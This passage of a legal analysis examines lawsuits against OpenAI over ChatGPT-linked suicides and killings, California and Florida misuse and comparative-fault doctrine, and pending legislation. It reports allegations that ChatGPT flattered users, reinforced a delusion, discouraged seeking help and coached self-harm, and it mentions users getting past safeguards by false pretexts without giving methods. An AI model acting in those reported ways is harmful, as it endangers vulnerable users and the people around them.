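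This is strong evidence that OpenAI now considers the problem foreseeable. What it knew, or should have known, before April 11, 2025 matters more for the lawsuit. The company wrote that it learned of the weakness "over time", which implies some earlier knowledge but gives no date. The Raines say that it found out either in testing before the launch or in the months afterwards, and hid the problem. An internal test result from before Adam's death would strongly support their claim. Even without one, they can argue that hours of conversation are ordinary use of a product built for conversation, so OpenAI should have tested for the weakness. The post helps them less on the question of false pretexts, which can also work in a short exchange.

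OpenAI has since introduced parental controls, in September 2025, and set up an expert council on well-being. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify. It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which most directly address the weakness OpenAI had admitted. OpenAI cited some of its new measures in its answer to the Raines, but it had introduced them only after Adam died, as CCStartup noted. They therefore reveal little about how well it protected him.

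The Raines call the changes cosmetic. They object that a parent has to find and turn on the controls, that a *Washington Post* reporter got around them within minutes, and that none of the council's eight members is an expert in suicide prevention. Mostly they object that OpenAI has not gone back to refusing conversations about self-harm, though they would have to show that refusal is safer for the people who start those conversations.

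### The coordinated cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that Raine be coordinated with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. The order does not include their reasons, but the Raines had filed first and may not have wanted to wait. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases after the hearing. The written order lists twelve because Murphy left out one for which he had no sign of proper notice.

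The lawyers who asked for coordination predicted that OpenAI would raise the same defenses in every case. OpenAI is likely to raise Section 230 in all of them, but the misuse defense depends much more on the individual. For example, several of the plaintiffs are adults, so the rule about parental consent does not apply to them.

Murphy's order also paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, which have grown to 33. OpenAI argues in them that ChatGPT is "a software-based service" and not a product. If Schulman agrees, the strict product liability claims would fail. The negligence claims could continue, and the dispute over Adam's conduct could continue with them, because comparative fault also applies to negligence.

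The families respond that they are suing over specific design decisions, the approach that Conway accepted in *Garcia*. The California precedents are mixed. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, a state trial judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product. Later that year, a federal judge in the social media litigation asked whether each disputed feature was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. That method would suit the Raines' claims about the memory feature and the missing age check. It is harder to apply to flattery, which is present in everything the model writes.

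Edelson PC (2026) wrote in May that courts handling the AI lawsuits were still working through threshold legal questions. Coverage from December 1, including KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, still presented OpenAI's liability as an open question. Neither a ruling on whether the Raines' claims are legally sufficient nor a trial date has been reported.

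## When does a user's misuse excuse the maker of a chatbot?

Under California law, which applies in Raine, a user's misuse fully excuses the maker only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Courts developed this rule for machines and household goods, so applying it to a chatbot involves some guesswork.

### California's rule on misuse

California's standard jury instructions, called CACI, cover misuse in instruction 1245, which CLM's *California Product Liability Resources* reproduces. To be excused, the maker must prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the maker's possession. It must also prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. It is not enough to show that the use was careless, or that most customers use the product more carefully.

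The plaintiff has to produce some evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The burden of proof then shifts to the maker. This rule was unsettled for years. According to Mondaq's *Products Liability Update* (2012), the committee that drafts the instructions had struggled with inconsistent decisions, some of which required plaintiffs to disprove misuse.

One case behind that debate is the California Court of Appeal's *Perez v. VAS S.p.A.* (2010). Juan Perez operated a machine that rewinds large rolls of paper. His employer had him wrap the finished rolls in plastic while the machine turned slowly, and the knife he used to cut the plastic caught and pulled his hand between two rollers. The court held that the manufacturer, VAS, had to prove that this use was unforeseeable. VAS still won because the trial judge had found the use unforeseeable.

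The Perez decision should encourage AI companies. The judge found the use unforeseeable even though Perez was doing his job as his employer had assigned it, and VAS employees had been in the factory while workers were still using an older machine the same way. The appeals court asked only whether substantial evidence supported that finding. A jury's decision in a chatbot case might be just as hard to predict.

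A product has to be reasonably safe for foreseeable misuse. Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* explains that the consumer-expectations instruction covers a product "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way. The maker can still win under the risk-benefit test, but the burden is on the maker to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

If the misuse was unforeseeable, a safer design may not matter. Ortega (1995), in *Romito v. Red Plastic Co*, held that the maker of a plastic skylight had no duty to prevent injuries from unforeseeable, accidental misuse, even though it could have built a stronger skylight. A family suing a chatbot's maker therefore can't win just by showing that a better safeguard was available.

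Some courts outside California excuse makers more readily. The law firm Winston & Strawn describes a case in which workers had cut the safety guard off a meat grinder. A federal appeals court in New York ruled that a maker is not responsible when someone destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable" the alteration. An AI company might compare circumvention to cutting off the guard. The comparison fits someone who downloads an openly released model and retrains it to stop refusing better than it fits a user who types a clever message, because the message doesn't change the software or the safeguards the next user gets.

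### Suicide as a superseding cause

California courts have a separate rule for suicide, which makes it harder for families to win. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the Court of Appeal explained that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could control it, because the suicide is then a superseding cause. The defendant may be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a federal appeals court applied this rule to the suicide of a 14-year-old whom a school official had threatened with punishment, and ruled for the school.

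OpenAI could argue that Adam Raine's weeks of preparation show he was in control of his actions, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. His parents could answer that months of conversation with it made him ill enough to lose that control. They might also cite *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), in which the California Supreme Court held that a hospital must take reasonable care to protect a patient it has reason to think may harm himself. The patient's own act does not excuse the hospital, because preventing that act was the hospital's job.

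OpenAI never had custody of Adam, which is an important difference. It did train ChatGPT to recognize suicidal users, so it can hardly say that it never expected any. But the rule in *Tate* depends on the person's control over the act, so proof that OpenAI foresaw suicides would not necessarily satisfy it. It is less clear how the rule applies to strict product liability, which does not require negligence.

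### Applying the rule to circumvention

A company's misuse defense is strongest when the user deliberately attacked a safeguard. The company would argue that the user knew about the safeguard, worked to defeat it and used a technique nobody had seen before. The plaintiff would answer that AI companies already test for such attacks. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of event was foreseeable, rather than its exact details, so the plaintiff probably has the better argument under instruction 1245. The jury could still assign the user a large share of the fault.

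The company may also argue that the user would have found the same information elsewhere. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that a basic internet search would have served the gunman, who had consulted ChatGPT, just as well. This argument is about causation, so it applies whether or not anyone circumvented a safeguard. It is weaker against a complaint that the chatbot encouraged the user or discouraged him from getting help, because a search engine would not have done that.

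If the user gave a false pretext, the company would say that it can't check why someone is asking. The plaintiff would say that people often lie about their reasons, and it is hard to see how such a lie could be "highly extraordinary". The main dispute would probably be about risks and benefits, and the company would have to prove that helping honest users justifies the danger of helping dishonest ones. It has a decent argument for general questions about medicines, but a much weaker one if the user had already written that he was in danger, because the same conversation then contained evidence against the pretext.

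If a safeguard weakened over a long, ordinary conversation, the company may have no misuse to prove. Its best argument is that the user ignored repeated advice to seek help or, against a failure-to-warn claim, that nobody could have known about the weakness when the company released the product.

It is hard to say which date to use when judging whether a chatbot's maker could have foreseen a misuse. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, from In Compliance Magazine, raises the question of whether an unforeseeable misuse becomes foreseeable once the maker learns, after the sale, that people have done it. The maker of a paper machine may have little control over one it sold years ago. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems and can change it at any time, so a plaintiff can argue that once the company learns of a misuse, that misuse should count as foreseeable from then on.

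### Terms of use and minors

Instruction 1245 concerns what misuse the company should have expected, which can include uses that its terms forbid. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on its chairs even if a label tells them not to. A company also cannot avoid strict product liability by contract. The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a car dealer's contractual limits on its liability did not affect a strict liability claim.

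A written ban can help the company as evidence of the user's fault, and it may also serve as a warning if it explains the danger. It does not automatically prove that the company foresaw the misuse. VAS's manual told operators never to go near rotating parts, yet VAS persuaded the judge that Perez's use was unforeseeable.

But the manual didn't mention wrapping rolls in plastic, whereas OpenAI's terms specifically forbid bypassing its safeguards. The more exactly a ban describes what the user did, the harder it is for the company to say the misuse was unexpected. Companies might fairly object that this penalizes them for writing clear rules. A company would be in a stronger position if it could show that it enforced the ban, for example by suspending accounts after repeated violations.

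A minor who backs out of the contract may still be partly at fault for his own harm. California jurors judge his conduct against what a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience would do, so a 16-year-old will often get a smaller share of the blame than an adult. A teenager's misuse may also be easier to foresee if the company knows teenagers use its product. But a capable 17-year-old who deliberately circumvents a safeguard could still bear much of the fault.

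### How shares of fault change the damages

Suppose the wrestler who got a dangerous diet from a chatbot suffers permanent injuries, and a jury values his losses at $10 million. Assume only he and the company are at fault.

California has pure comparative fault, so a plaintiff's damages fall by his percentage of fault, however high it is. Justia's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009) confirms that jurors may count misuse toward that percentage if it was a substantial factor in the injury. Florida also reduces damages by the plaintiff's share of fault, but since March 2023 section 768.81 of the Florida Statutes has barred a plaintiff who is more than 50 percent at fault for his own harm from recovering anything. The bar applies to product liability and negligence claims, except those for medical negligence.

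| Jury's finding | California | Florida |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User 30% at fault | $7 million | $7 million |
| User 60% at fault | $4 million | $0 |
| User's misuse was a superseding cause | $0 | $0 |

If the jury found him 50 percent at fault, he would get $5 million in either state. At 51 percent, he would get $4.9 million in California and nothing in Florida. A company in Florida therefore has less need to prove that the misuse was unforeseeable, because it can defeat the claim by persuading the jury that the user was mostly to blame.

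### When the victim was not the user

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in a California state court that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusion that his mother was a threat to his life. Fortune (2025) described the suit as the first to connect a chatbot to a homicide.

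Adams had not agreed to any terms of use or circumvented any safeguard in those conversations, so OpenAI can't reduce her estate's damages by arguing that she misused the chatbot. It can still blame her son. Under CACI 432, the instruction on superseding causes, OpenAI would have to prove that his conduct came after its own, that a reasonable person would find his conduct highly unusual, that OpenAI had no reason to expect it, and that the resulting harm was different in kind from what OpenAI could have expected.

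Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* cites authorities holding that a third party's negligent act is not a superseding cause if it is "a normal response to a situation created by the defendant's conduct" and is not extraordinarily negligent. The bank could try to extend that reasoning to Soelberg's violence by arguing that ChatGPT helped create the delusion he acted on, although a killing is an unusual response to a conversation. What OpenAI had reason to expect would depend heavily on what he wrote.

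Even if the killing was not a superseding cause, Soelberg's share of the fault could reduce the damages OpenAI owes. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of noneconomic damages, such as the loss of a person's companionship. By contrast, Florida's Supreme Court held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) that a store and its landlord, sued for negligence over a shooting in their parking lot, could not shift part of the fault to the gunman.

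Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, filed a separate federal suit over his own death. He was both the user and the victim in that case, so OpenAI can raise comparative fault and the suicide rule against his estate. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because of the bank's state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal (2026). He ruled only on whether both cases could proceed at once, not on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

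OpenAI took another approach after the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reported that state authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave him information. In its September 2026 motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that it could not have known his plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

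Arguing that a company owed no duty has a practical advantage over a misuse defense, because duty is a legal question that a judge can often answer from the complaint, whereas misuse usually requires evidence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that in October the widow suing OpenAI over a shooting told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company either.

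OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is weaker once someone has told it about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account the day it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused it of refusing to act for months. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

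### Attempts to change the rule

California no longer lets a company avoid liability by arguing that its AI model acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law still allows OpenAI to argue that Adam misused ChatGPT. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants keep every other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault. OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that nobody is responsible for ChatGPT's replies because nobody chose them, although it is unclear whether the law applies to a suit filed before it took effect.

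The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create federal product liability rules for AI. Developers could be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer, roughly someone who puts a developer's system to use, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would also void contract terms that waive a consumer's rights or unreasonably limit liability, which could defeat a clause making users accept all the risk. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced.

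State governments are suing under consumer protection law. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge sent that case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

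In a family's lawsuit, OpenAI can argue that a user who circumvented its safeguards is partly to blame. A state that accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers can use the same facts against it, because safeguards that users easily get around suggest that the company exaggerated how safe ChatGPT was. Comparative fault is also less useful to OpenAI when a state seeks penalties or a court order rather than compensation for one person's injury. OpenAI's best answer is probably that it never promised perfect safeguards. It responded to the eight suits by saying that "no system can be perfect" and pointing to its parental controls and protections for teenagers. Whether that answer succeeds will depend on what OpenAI told the public before the suits.
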